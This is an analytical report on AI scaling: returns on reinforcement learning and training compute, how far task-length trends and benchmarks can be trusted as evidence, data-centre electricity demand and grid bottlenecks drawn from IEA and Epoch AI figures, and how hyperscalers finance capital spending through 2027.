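Ord later applied the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in one of the essays listed in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. One plots the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for elite high-school students, against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against the compute used for inference. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, and OpenAI left the numbers off them.

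Ord estimates that each compute axis covers a factor of about 100. Over that range, more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The reinforcement learning line is roughly half as steep, so matching the gain from a tenfold increase in inference would take about 100 times the reinforcement learning compute, and matching the gain from a hundredfold increase would take about 10,000 times.

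He checks this against a chart from the launch of o3, o1's successor. It shows the AIME score rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute grew 10,000-fold, which is close to the same slope. Comparing the two models also supports the estimate, since o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many reasoning tokens to match o3's scores.

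Charts like these can support only a rough ratio. The literal readings are 60 points for inference and 33 for reinforcement learning, which would make a tenfold increase in inference compute equivalent to a 66-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute, rather than 100-fold. If the line for reinforcement learning had risen by 40 points, the answer would be 32-fold, so misreading an unlabelled chart by a few points can change the result by a factor of two. Part of the gain on the inference chart also comes from the earlier reinforcement learning, because much of that training's benefit comes from teaching a model to make good use of long reasoning.

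Results from one mathematics competition are also weak evidence about gains on other tasks. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell.

Controlled experiments give a clearer picture of the curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* fits the results of reinforcement learning with an S-curve:

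- share of the possible gain achieved = 1 ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a tenfold increase in compute from C_mid takes the model from 50% to 91% of the possible gain, and another tenfold increase takes it to 99%. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

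Some changes in method raised the ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the curve's maximum pass rate from 52% to 61%. Many other changes only brought the model to the same ceiling faster. Ord's view that better methods only reduce the compute needed for each step is therefore too strong, at least for reinforcement learning. But these experiments extrapolated by a factor of two and used models far smaller than those at the frontier. Cheng and colleagues treat both the S-curve and the straight line on a logarithmic chart as local approximations, and found that the reliability of the predictions varied with the training data and the test.

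Ord's argument about total training compute is stronger because it doesn't rely on slopes read from a chart. Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to the total at first because it started so small. If it grows from 1% to 10% of the compute used for pre-training, the total rises by only 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times larger. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached equality in July 2025. In October 2025, Ord concluded that the gains available for little extra compute were almost over.

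### From prediction error to finished work

A small fall in loss can bring a much larger improvement on a test. By the formula, Chinchilla's loss was 2.8% below Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide abrupt changes in what a model can do.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, explain how small gains could add up. Suppose that a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is:

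- H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. Its score on a short test would rise by less than one percentage point, but it could complete tasks ten times as long.

This reply to Ord is weaker than it first appears, because the error rate also had to fall tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%. When mistakes are rare, the length of task a model can complete is inversely proportional to its error rate per step. If that rate fell as slowly as the loss above the floor, by 29% for each tenfold increase in compute, the model could complete tasks only 1.4 times as long. The reply works best if errors on useful tasks fall faster than loss does, and whether they do is an empirical question.

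Real models also break the formula's assumptions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with numbers attached and asked them to keep a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for longer, even though most of the smaller ones were nearly perfect on the first step. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in the context, a problem that reasoning before answering fixed but greater size did not. GPT-5 with reasoning completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, while DeepSeek-V3 without written reasoning failed to complete four. The largest gains therefore came from a new method and more inference compute. The evidence on size alone is thin because the experiment included at most four sizes in each model family.

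In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate more directly how task length grows with compute. They use the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. To hold methods constant, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The time horizon grew as compute to the power 0.454, so ten times the compute made it 2.8 times as long, and doubling it took 4.6 times the compute.

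The 2.8-fold figure is probably the most useful single estimate of the return on compute, but it is far from settled. It is based on two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred many of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also saw some levelling off among the largest models. A curve that allows for this fits the data slightly better, and it implies that each further tenfold increase in compute multiplies the time horizon by less than 2.8.

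Whether a horizon 2.8 times as long justifies six times the training cost depends on what the longer tasks are worth. Value may rise faster than task length, because a model that can finish a whole project may be worth far more than one that finishes a third of it and needs a person for the rest. A participant in the discussion of Ord's essays finds the simplest assumption, that a task is worth the human wages it saves, implausible. Under that assumption, six times the training cost would buy tasks worth only 2.8 times as much. A developer also pays for training once and can then sell any number of tasks, so company accounts are better evidence than scaling laws of whether the cost is justified.

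### Why progress per year is a different measure

The gains from compute look much larger in trends over time than in estimates that hold methods fixed. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew 3.3-fold a year, while training compute grew fivefold a year over most of that period. If all the progress came from compute, a tenfold increase would make the time horizon 5.5 times as long, twice what Whitfill and colleagues found.

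The difference arises because methods were improving at the same time. Whitfill and colleagues express this in terms of growth rates:

- growth in time horizon = 0.454 × (growth in compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

Dividing yearly progress by yearly growth in compute attributes all of the progress to compute, including the part that came from researchers' work. A serious objection to separating the two is that researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, these experiments drive all the improvement in methods, so halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of the time horizon. On that assumption, the 2.8-fold estimate is right for the final training run but too low for a developer's total research compute.

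The recent part of METR's trend is also hard to interpret. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which are too easy for the best models. The measure covers software tasks and requires a model to succeed just half the time, while many employers would want a success rate closer to 99%. Time horizons at 80% reliability are shorter, and Whitfill and colleagues expect a slowdown in compute growth to delay them more than those at 50%.

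Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has the same attribution problem. Compute grows fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, so the index's recent rise of 14 points a year equals 20 points for each tenfold increase in compute. For models without reasoning, the rise was 6 points a year, or less than 9 for each tenfold increase. Compute alone can't explain both rates. Reasoning models also had a new training method and used more inference.

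The index does support the reply that developers have found new kinds of scaling when an old one disappointed. It also counts against the more pessimistic reading of Ord's forecast. More than a year after he wrote that cheap gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over, the November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's trends still showed the frontier rising in a straight line. Perhaps those gains lasted longer than he expected, or developers found others. Ord expects developers to settle on a mixture of pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference. But a new kind of scaling is cheap only while it is a small part of the budget, and developers can't plan when they will find the next one.

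### A wall on a test with a ceiling

Estimating gains from benchmark scores causes a different error. In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) fitted an S-curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and found that it flattened near 95%. On this curve, a tenfold increase in compute would add about 12 points at 10²⁵ FLOP, about 3 at 10²⁶, and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷. He concluded that the next generation of models would be only marginally better, at drastically higher cost.

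The forecast was wrong, since the frontier of Epoch AI's index kept rising at the same pace. Shukla's curve may still describe MMLU-Pro quite well, because scores on any test with a maximum flatten once models answer most questions correctly, whether or not the models are still improving at harder work. Going from 90% to 95% halves the number of mistakes, and so does going from 95% to 97.5%, but the second gain adds only half as many points.

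Shukla also anchored the curve to just two models, too few to establish where it flattens. He used 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in the Chinchilla formula that is the exponent for the number of weights. The exponent for compute is about 0.15.

The steep part of an S-curve, by contrast, can make future gains look too large. On OpenAI's o3 chart, the AIME score rose by about 62 points as reinforcement learning compute grew by four orders of magnitude. Extending that line by one more order of magnitude would give a score above 100%. To measure the gain from a tenfold increase, a test needs questions that the best models still often fail, and the models compared should differ in compute but use the same methods. Developers rarely publish such comparisons for their largest models, so the 2.8-fold estimate still depends on two families of models from 2024.

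## Measuring the demand against the world's electricity

The world's data centres use less than 2% of its electricity, and training AI models takes a small part of that. Even the largest training run that forecasters expect by 2030 would use less than 0.5% of the world's electricity. But a run needs its electricity at one site, or a few linked ones, by a particular date, and getting grid power to a site often takes longer than building it.

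### The world total and how the IEA estimates it

The most widely used figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation that advises governments on energy. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), the IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, slightly more than 1.5% of global demand. This was 17% more than in 2024, while global electricity demand grew by 3% (IEA, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*). Consumption at AI-focused sites, which hold large numbers of servers built around specialised chips, grew by 50% (IEA, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*).

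The exact share depends on whether the 485 TWh is divided by the world's electricity consumption or its generation. The world consumed 28,200 TWh in 2025, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* (2026), which makes the share 1.7%. It generated 32,402 TWh, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026), which makes the share 1.5%. Generation is higher because power plants use some of their own output and grids lose some of the rest on the way to customers. The gap between the two shares is about as large as a year's growth in the share, so shares from different years are comparable only if they use the same basis.

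Data centres' electricity use is growing fast, but from a small base, so the amounts added are still modest. Data centres used about 70 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, while the world's total consumption rose by roughly 820 TWh, so they accounted for 8 or 9% of the increase. The IEA expects them to account for slightly less than 10% of growth up to 2030. Factories, electric vehicles and air conditioning together add far more.

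Data on the sector are patchy, so the IEA estimates its electricity use from the equipment. It starts with the number of servers of each type that manufacturers have shipped and expect to ship, and works out how much electricity they use. It then adds the electricity used by other equipment in the buildings. Servers account for about 60% of a modern data centre's consumption, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. Cooling takes about 7% at an efficient hyperscaler site and more than 30% at some older company sites.

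This method keeps the forecast close to what factories can make, regardless of what developers announce. In April 2025 the IEA projected 945 TWh for 2030. A year later, after the largest technology companies had announced a 75% rise in capital spending, it projected 950 TWh, or about 3% of world demand. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, raised the figure to 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The method's weakness is its reliance on the industry's own shipment projections, which reach only about five years ahead. Beyond 2030 the IEA must make assumptions about demand, and its scenarios differ more widely.

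| IEA scenario | Main assumption | Use in 2035 | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headwinds | Slower adoption of AI, persistent shortages | about 700 TWh | under 2% |
| High Efficiency | Same services as the base case with better hardware and software | about 970 TWh | 2.6% |
| Base | Central projection | about 1,200 TWh | about 3% |
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption, fewer shortages | over 1,700 TWh | about 4.4% |

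The scenarios come from the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025). The Lift-Off figures imply world demand of nearly 39,000 TWh in 2035, and the base-case share is calculated from that total. In 2026 the IEA kept its framework but judged that shortages had made the fastest growth less likely before 2030, and that growth after 2030 could exceed its expectations once they ease.

### From data centres to training

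Most data-centre electricity is not used to train AI. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use 465 TWh in 2030, a little over three times as much as in 2025, which implies that they used about 150 TWh in 2025. That was roughly 30% of all data-centre electricity use that year and 0.5% of the world's. These figures only approximate AI's share, because some AI work runs in conventional data centres and AI-focused ones can do other work.

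Training accounts for part of AI's electricity use. In a summary of its 2025 white paper with EPRI, Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and inference each made up about a third. A third of 150 TWh is 50 TWh, or less than 0.2% of the world's electricity. Epoch AI said it wasn't clear how the split would change, but by April 2026 the IEA considered that the balance had "already shifted decisively from training to inference".

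OpenAI's figures suggest that final training runs used much less electricity. Half of its compute went to research and development in 2025, and final runs accounted for a tenth of its research and development spending in 2024. If the same proportions applied to the 150 TWh, final runs used 7.5 TWh. This estimate applies one company's proportions to the whole industry and treats shares of spending as shares of electricity. The wide range of estimates, from 7.5 to 50 TWh, reflects how little people outside the companies know.

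Ordinary chatbot use can't account for the rest. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours, and OpenAI gave an average of 0.34 for ChatGPT. The IEA allowed a generous 1 watt-hour for each of 10 billion prompts a day, about four times ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025:

- 10 billion × 1 watt-hour × 365 days = 3.65 TWh a year

This is less than 1% of what data centres use. The IEA infers that most of the planned capacity must be for heavier work, such as training, video and AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. It also notes that no company that publishes its energy use per prompt has said how it will divide its future capacity.

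Agents could raise AI's total electricity use much faster than chat could. The IEA gives an indicative figure of 50 watt-hours for an agent task that uses a reasoning model, counting only the GPUs. Ten billion such tasks a day would use about 180 TWh a year, more than all AI-focused sites used in 2025. Training's share of AI electricity could therefore keep falling even as training uses more. For the same reason, slower growth in training compute alone would not lower the IEA's 2030 projection much.

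### One very large run against the world's supply

The supercomputer that Pilz and colleagues project for June 2030 would need 9 GW. If it ran at full power all year, it would use:

- 9 GW × 8,760 hours = 79 TWh
- 79 TWh ÷ 28,200 TWh = 0.28% of the world's consumption in 2025

The IEA expects the world to use 33,600 TWh of electricity in 2030, and the machine's share would be 0.23%. A single 100-day run would use 22 TWh, or less than 0.1% of the total.

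A training run 1,000 times larger than Grok 4's would take 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. In the worked example, a run of Grok 4's size uses about 0.5 TWh, so the larger run would use about 500 TWh on the same hardware, slightly more than all the world's data centres used in 2025. No developer would train it on the same hardware, though, and on the current trend a run this large is not due until late 2029.

The run would use about 115 TWh if leading chips keep becoming 40% more efficient each year. It would use about 185 TWh if efficiency improves by 26% a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for a broader set of chips. These amounts are between 0.3 and 0.6% of the world's expected electricity consumption in 2030. The IEA gives a similar rate of 30 to 40% a year for leading chips but says the gains are gradually slowing, so the 26% rate may be safer for planning.

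Total electricity use has so far risen as efficiency has improved, because developers have used cheaper computing to train larger models and customers have used more computing. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency by 40%, the energy used by the largest training run grows about 3.6-fold a year. Starting from 115 TWh in late 2029, the largest run would by about mid-2034 need as much electricity as the whole world is expected to use in 2030. On the same trend, that run would cost more than $50 trillion, so developers would run out of money before they reached the limit set by the world's electricity supply.

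### Requests, capacity and consumption

Many alarming figures about data centres measure how much power developers have requested. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT had requests from large users for about 63 GW in December 2024, 130 GW four months later and more than 230 GW in January 2026. Data centres made up about three-quarters of the requests in December 2024. The highest demand recorded on the Texas grid is 85 GW.

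The IEA warns that developers will build only a limited and uncertain share of the projects that make up the 230 GW. If all of them were built and ran at full power all year, they would use about 2,000 TWh, four times what the world's data centres used in 2025. The same caution applies to Britain, where 140 proposed schemes could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

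Finished sites also draw much less power than their capacity. The world's data centres have about 120 GW of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's report on the November outlook, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026). They consumed 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 GW, or about 46% of that capacity. The dates of the two figures don't match exactly, but the share is in line with the 40 to 50% that experts gave Epoch AI in 2024. Operators leave a margin for peaks and fill new buildings with servers gradually.

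The IEA tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite and expects them to have about 50 GW of capacity when complete. Tom's Hardware likens that to adding a second Great Britain to the world's power demand. The comparison works for peak demand only if every site draws its full capacity at once. At the average load of existing data centres, the sites would draw about 23 GW.

Another mistake is to confuse gigawatts with terawatt-hours. A 1 GW site takes almost six weeks at full power to use 1 TWh, so a forecast in gigawatts is a poor guide to annual consumption unless the average load is also known.

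Figures for energy use go out of date quickly, and relying on them can produce estimates that are too high or too low. Google reported that energy per Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, so multiplying an earlier figure by today's traffic would greatly overstate consumption. In the early 2010s, better equipment largely offset the growth in data-centre work, so forecasts based on the growth in computing alone would have been much too high. But data-centre consumption then grew 12% a year from 2019 to 2024, so forecasts that assumed it would stay nearly flat would have been too low.

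### Why local power comes first

A developer can build a data centre in two or three years, but much of the equipment needed to power it takes at least that long to arrive.

| Requirement | Typical wait in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years |
| Gas turbines | about 5 years |
| Grid connection | up to 5 to 10 years in many places |
| New chip factory | about 2 years |

Because the waits overlap, a project is delayed only by the longest one, which can be the wait for transmission lines. Tom's Hardware reports that renewable power plants take one to five years to complete and that transmission works can take three to five times longer. A country can therefore generate enough electricity but be unable to deliver it to a particular site.

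These delays are long compared with the pace of scaling. The power draw of the largest training run has grown about 2.2-fold a year, and at that rate it would grow roughly 50-fold in the five years it takes to get a gas turbine. To keep up, a developer with a 0.2 GW training cluster would have to order equipment for 10 GW today, long before knowing whether the next model will earn enough to justify it.

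A 1 GW site costs $8.5 billion a year, and electricity is only about 7% of that. A finished site that waits a year for its power connection still costs its owner most of that sum, so developers will pay well above the normal price for power that arrives sooner.

Many American developers are planning their own gas-fired plants for this reason. *Powering the Digital Economy* (Kauf, 2026) counted 47 GW of such projects. Satellite images show that developers have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of them. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of such plants worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States.

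A site that leaves the grid has to supply its own backup. The IEA calculates that a developer has to build 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generation for every 1 GW of demand. AI computing makes this harder because the load can swing by more than half of a site's rated capacity within a second, and gas plants can't easily follow it without batteries. Developers who buy turbines also join the same queue as utilities. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, and it isn't clear that large sites with their own gas plants will open any sooner.

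Small nuclear reactors will come too late for most of the current plans. Data-centre companies had signed conditional agreements for 45 GW of them by the end of 2025, but the IEA expects the first to start only around 2030. A quicker option is a flexible connection, in which the site agrees to cut its demand when the grid is short of power. This suits training better than services that answer customers in real time, although every pause leaves expensive chips idle.

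Developers can also split a training run between sites, and Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses. Each site then draws less power through its grid connection, but the run needs the same amount of power in total, and the sites need fast links to exchange results.

High-bandwidth memory is scarce as well as power. AI chips need large amounts of it, and the shortage began to limit server production in late 2025. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory makers can supply enough for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. Until then, spare electricity alone would not remove the limit on growth.

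### How a 2024 forecast has held up

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that training runs of up to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. They considered several possible limits separately.

| Limit | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
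|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in computing | minimum time for each training step | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last limit exists because a model has to complete many training steps in order, and extra chips can't shorten each step indefinitely. Sevilla and colleagues expected power to limit scaling first and chip production second.

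Their power estimate compares what a run would need with what one company could get. They started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a cluster rated at 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. They expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again and runs to last three times as long:

- power needed: 27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) = about 6 GW

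For the supply, they expected American data centres to grow from about 40 GW of capacity to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW of that and leave 30 GW for AI. They guessed that the best-supplied company would have a third of the AI capacity and could devote 80% of its share to one run:

- power available: 30 GW × 0.33 × 0.8 = about 8 GW

Sevilla and colleagues assumed that training compute would grow fourfold a year. Their forecast of demand has held up through Grok 4, which is as far as anyone can check it. Training compute grew 25-fold in the 28 months from GPT-4 to Grok 4, almost exactly the assumed rate. If growth continued at that rate, the largest training run would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2029.

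The forecast of supply now looks too low. In later work with EPRI, Epoch AI considered more than 50 GW of American AI capacity plausible by 2030, compared with 30 GW in the 2024 calculation. The large AI sites the IEA tracks worldwide grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in the two years to September 2026. Amazon's 1.1 GW site at New Carlisle is already within the range Sevilla and colleagues gave for a single campus in 2030.

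The guess about one company's share looks too high, at least for the independent developers. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the United States has half the world's capacity and hosts all of theirs, they average 15 to 20% of the American total each. At the middle of that range, 30 GW of AI capacity would give one of them about 4 GW for a run, less than the 6 GW the run needs. With 50 GW, it would have 7 GW. A 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run is therefore still feasible on these assumptions, but with little to spare.

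Sevilla and colleagues also correctly identified high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the stage that joins memory and processor, as the weak points in chip production. The order in which the limits take effect is less certain than they suggested, since memory was holding back server production in early 2026 alongside power. They thought a determined buyer could expand gas or solar supply within three to five years. Turbines now take about five years, which puts gas at the slow end of that range.

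The forecast covers only what is technically possible. It is good evidence that physics and manufacturing allow three more years of fourfold growth, but it is no guide to whether investors or lenders will provide the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

### Where the demand falls and who pays

Data centres are concentrated in certain places, and in some of those states, cities and regions they use 20 to 30% of the electricity, well above their share worldwide. Europe's main clusters are in Dublin, London, Amsterdam, Frankfurt and Paris, and in a country as small as Ireland a single cluster can account for most of the growth in electricity demand. Northern Virginia, the largest cluster in the United States, had nearly 300 data centres with about 5 GW of peak capacity in 2024. Sevilla and colleagues expected its capacity to reach about 10 GW by 2030.

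New construction is reinforcing the pattern. About 65% of the data centres under construction worldwide are in existing clusters, which already have networks, skilled workers and customers. AI sites also tend to be near cities. Kauf found that 19 of the 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States were within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people.

In the United States, data centres account for almost half of the expected growth in electricity demand to 2030, according to the IEA's *Artificial intelligence*. In Japan they account for more than half, and in Malaysia for as much as a fifth. In 2025 the IEA projected that American data centres would use about 240 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, an increase of 130%. Their consumption per person would rise from 540 to more than 1,200 kilowatt-hours a year, about a tenth of what an American household uses.

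Whether this raises household bills depends on spare capacity and on who pays for new equipment. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $10 billion a year and sells 100 TWh, so that each kilowatt-hour carries 10 cents of fixed cost. New data centres then buy another 20 TWh. If the existing plants and lines can supply them, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls to 8.3 cents. If the utility needs new plants and lines costing $3 billion a year and spreads that cost over all its customers, the figure rises to 10.8 cents. If the data centres pay the $3 billion themselves, other customers' costs don't have to rise.

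The evidence so far doesn't show that rising demand has generally increased electricity prices. Kauf compared changes in real electricity prices and in demand between 2019 and 2024 across American states, European countries and parts of Asia, including Virginia and Ireland, and concluded that higher demand doesn't necessarily bring higher prices. Tom's Hardware reports that the November outlook also found no clear relationship yet between data centre growth and electricity prices.

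These comparisons are too coarse to rule out that data centres have raised prices in a particular town. A state's average price can stay flat while one utility's customers pay for a new substation. Kauf's data also end in 2024, before most of the recent growth in AI sites, and customers pay for new power plants and lines over many years. Developers often ask for larger connections than they need at first. If the expected demand never arrives, other customers may have to pay for the equipment built to serve it.

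Some claims that data centres have driven up household bills are just as weak. A household's bill may have risen by 30% since a data centre opened nearby, but the same years included the energy crisis of 2022 and the later conflict in the Middle East. To work out how much of the increase the data centre caused, an analyst has to estimate what the utility would have spent and charged without it. Multiplying the whole increase by the data centre's share of demand can give the wrong answer, because that share can differ greatly from its share of the new costs.

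Local concerns about bills and the environment blocked or delayed 20 American data centre projects in the second quarter of 2025, according to figures from the research group Data Center Watch cited by the IEA. These projects represented $98 billion in planned investment. For comparison, Asianet Newsable puts worldwide investment in data centres at $565 billion in 2025. However, the $98 billion would have been spread over several years, and some of the delayed projects may still go ahead.

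Governments and grid operators have also set limits directly. Alberta's government had tried to attract data centres, but developers requested 16 GW, more than the Canadian province's peak demand, and the grid operator imposed a temporary cap of 1.2 GW. Singapore stopped approving new projects in 2019 and has since invited applications for only 200 MW. At least 37 US states had tax incentives for data centres in late 2025. The IEA warns that growing opposition could put these incentives at risk, which would make new sites more expensive even where the grid can supply them.

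## Finding out how data centres are paid for

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their guidance for the whole year totals $720 billion to $740 billion. Early in the AI boom, the largest cloud companies paid for most of their data centres with their own cash. They now also borrow, sell shares and sign leases that don't yet count as debt, so capital expenditure figures alone no longer show where the money comes from.

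### One company's accounts

The accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, for the third quarter of 2026 contain most of the items a reader needs.

| Item | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $42.3 billion | Cash from running the business, after operating costs |
| Capital expenditure | $51.4 billion | Cash spent on servers, buildings and other long-lived assets |
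| Free cash flow | –$9.1 billion | Operating cash flow minus capital expenditure |
| Notes sold | $28.7 billion | New borrowing |
| Shares sold | $12.4 billion | New money from shareholders |
| Cash and securities | $265.1 billion | Savings at the end of the quarter |
| Purchase commitments | $924 billion | Future orders that Alphabet has agreed to pay for |
| Leases not yet begun, and other obligations | $152 billion | Mostly future rent on unfinished sites |

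The first six figures come from IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* and the last two from Fitzgerald. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that capex was 121% of operating cash flow.

Alphabet reported a profit of $26.2 billion for the same quarter. Profit can be high while free cash flow is negative because the full price of a server is subtracted from free cash flow when the company pays for it, but is subtracted from profit gradually over the years the server is expected to last. Profit also includes changes in the value of shares the company owns in other companies. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon reported a profit of $30.3 billion, which included pre-tax gains of $16.8 billion on its investments in Anthropic. Amazon couldn't spend those gains on data centres without selling some of its stake.

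One quarter's free cash flow can mislead, too. Alphabet's operating cash flow was lower than usual because the company paid a $5.2 billion European Commission fine. Without the fine, free cash flow would have been –$3.9 billion. But Alphabet has to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its guidance. If its operating cash flow recovers to $47.5 billion, free cash flow will be between –$16 billion and –$26 billion.

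Alphabet had negative free cash flow in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* reports that analysts expect the outflow to continue until the quarter ending in September 2027. Alphabet raised $41 billion from lenders and shareholders, more than four times its shortfall, even though its savings would have covered the whole amount, so it was probably preparing for larger bills.

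### Why reports of Amazon's cash flow disagree

In the 12 months to the end of September, Amazon had operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of –$42.4 billion, according to its third-quarter results (Amazon, 2026). It therefore spent about $211 billion on property and equipment, after subtracting the proceeds of asset sales and incentives. Some press reports put its latest free cash flow at –$61.8 billion, but that is not the figure for this period.

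The –$61.8 billion comes from the research firm GlobalData, as reported by IT-Online. It probably covers only January to September, because the same article gives Alphabet's capex as $132 billion, which is Alphabet's total for those nine months. The two Amazon figures are compatible if the company generated about $19 billion in the last quarter of 2025, which is plausible because holiday shopping brings in a lot of cash. A 12-month total is the better guide because Amazon's business is so seasonal.

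The $42.4 billion is also easy to mistake for a single quarter's outflow. CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* opens with a "massive cash burn in the third quarter" and then gives the 12-month figure. Comparing successive 12-month totals avoids the problem. Amazon's free cash flow was $38.2 billion in 2024, $14.8 billion in the year to September 2025 and $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026. It fell to –$7.6 billion in the year to June and –$42.4 billion in the year to September.

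Capex also has several definitions. For Amazon's third quarter, Bao Yilong of *Wallstreetcn* gives $75.9 billion, CNA gives $77.3 billion and Fitzgerald gives $78.7 billion. Fitzgerald includes finance leases, which work much like buying equipment on credit. The lowest figure may subtract sale proceeds and incentives. The gap is less than 4%, but taking one year's figure from one source and the next year's from another will make the growth rate slightly wrong.

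### Forecasts for 2027

The credit rating agencies Moody's and S&P Global Ratings both expect capex to rise sharply in 2027, but they count different companies. Key4biz reports Moody's forecast in *Investimenti AI a oltre 1.000 miliardi di dollari nel 2027*, and S&P published its own in *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026). The table also includes the average analyst forecast that the bond investor PIMCO cited in May 2026.

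| Forecast | Companies counted | Capex in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts, cited by PIMCO | The five largest hyperscalers | $870 billion |
| S&P | Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX | over $1.3 trillion |
| Moody's | Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave | over $1 trillion |
| Fitzgerald | Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | about $1 trillion |

S&P's total includes SpaceX, which builds AI data centres as well as rockets. Moody's leaves SpaceX out and counts CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company that specialises in AI. Both agencies give only a minimum, so the $0.3 trillion difference between their forecasts is not an estimate of SpaceX's spending. S&P's $1.3 trillion "by 2027" makes sense only as a figure for one year, not as a running total, because Moody's expects its six companies to spend over $800 billion in 2026 alone.

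### From cash to credit

The big four's combined free cash flow fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. S&P expects free operating cash flow, its version of the measure, to be negative at all six companies in its analysis in both 2026 and 2027, and doesn't project a recovery until 2029.

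Moody's figures give a rough idea of how much outside money the build-out needs. Its six companies generated $644 billion in cash after dividends in the year to June 2026, at least $156 billion less than their expected capex for 2026, though the two periods only partly overlap. If that cash flow grows by 25% and capex reaches exactly $1 trillion in 2027, the companies will need about $195 billion from lenders, shareholders or their savings.

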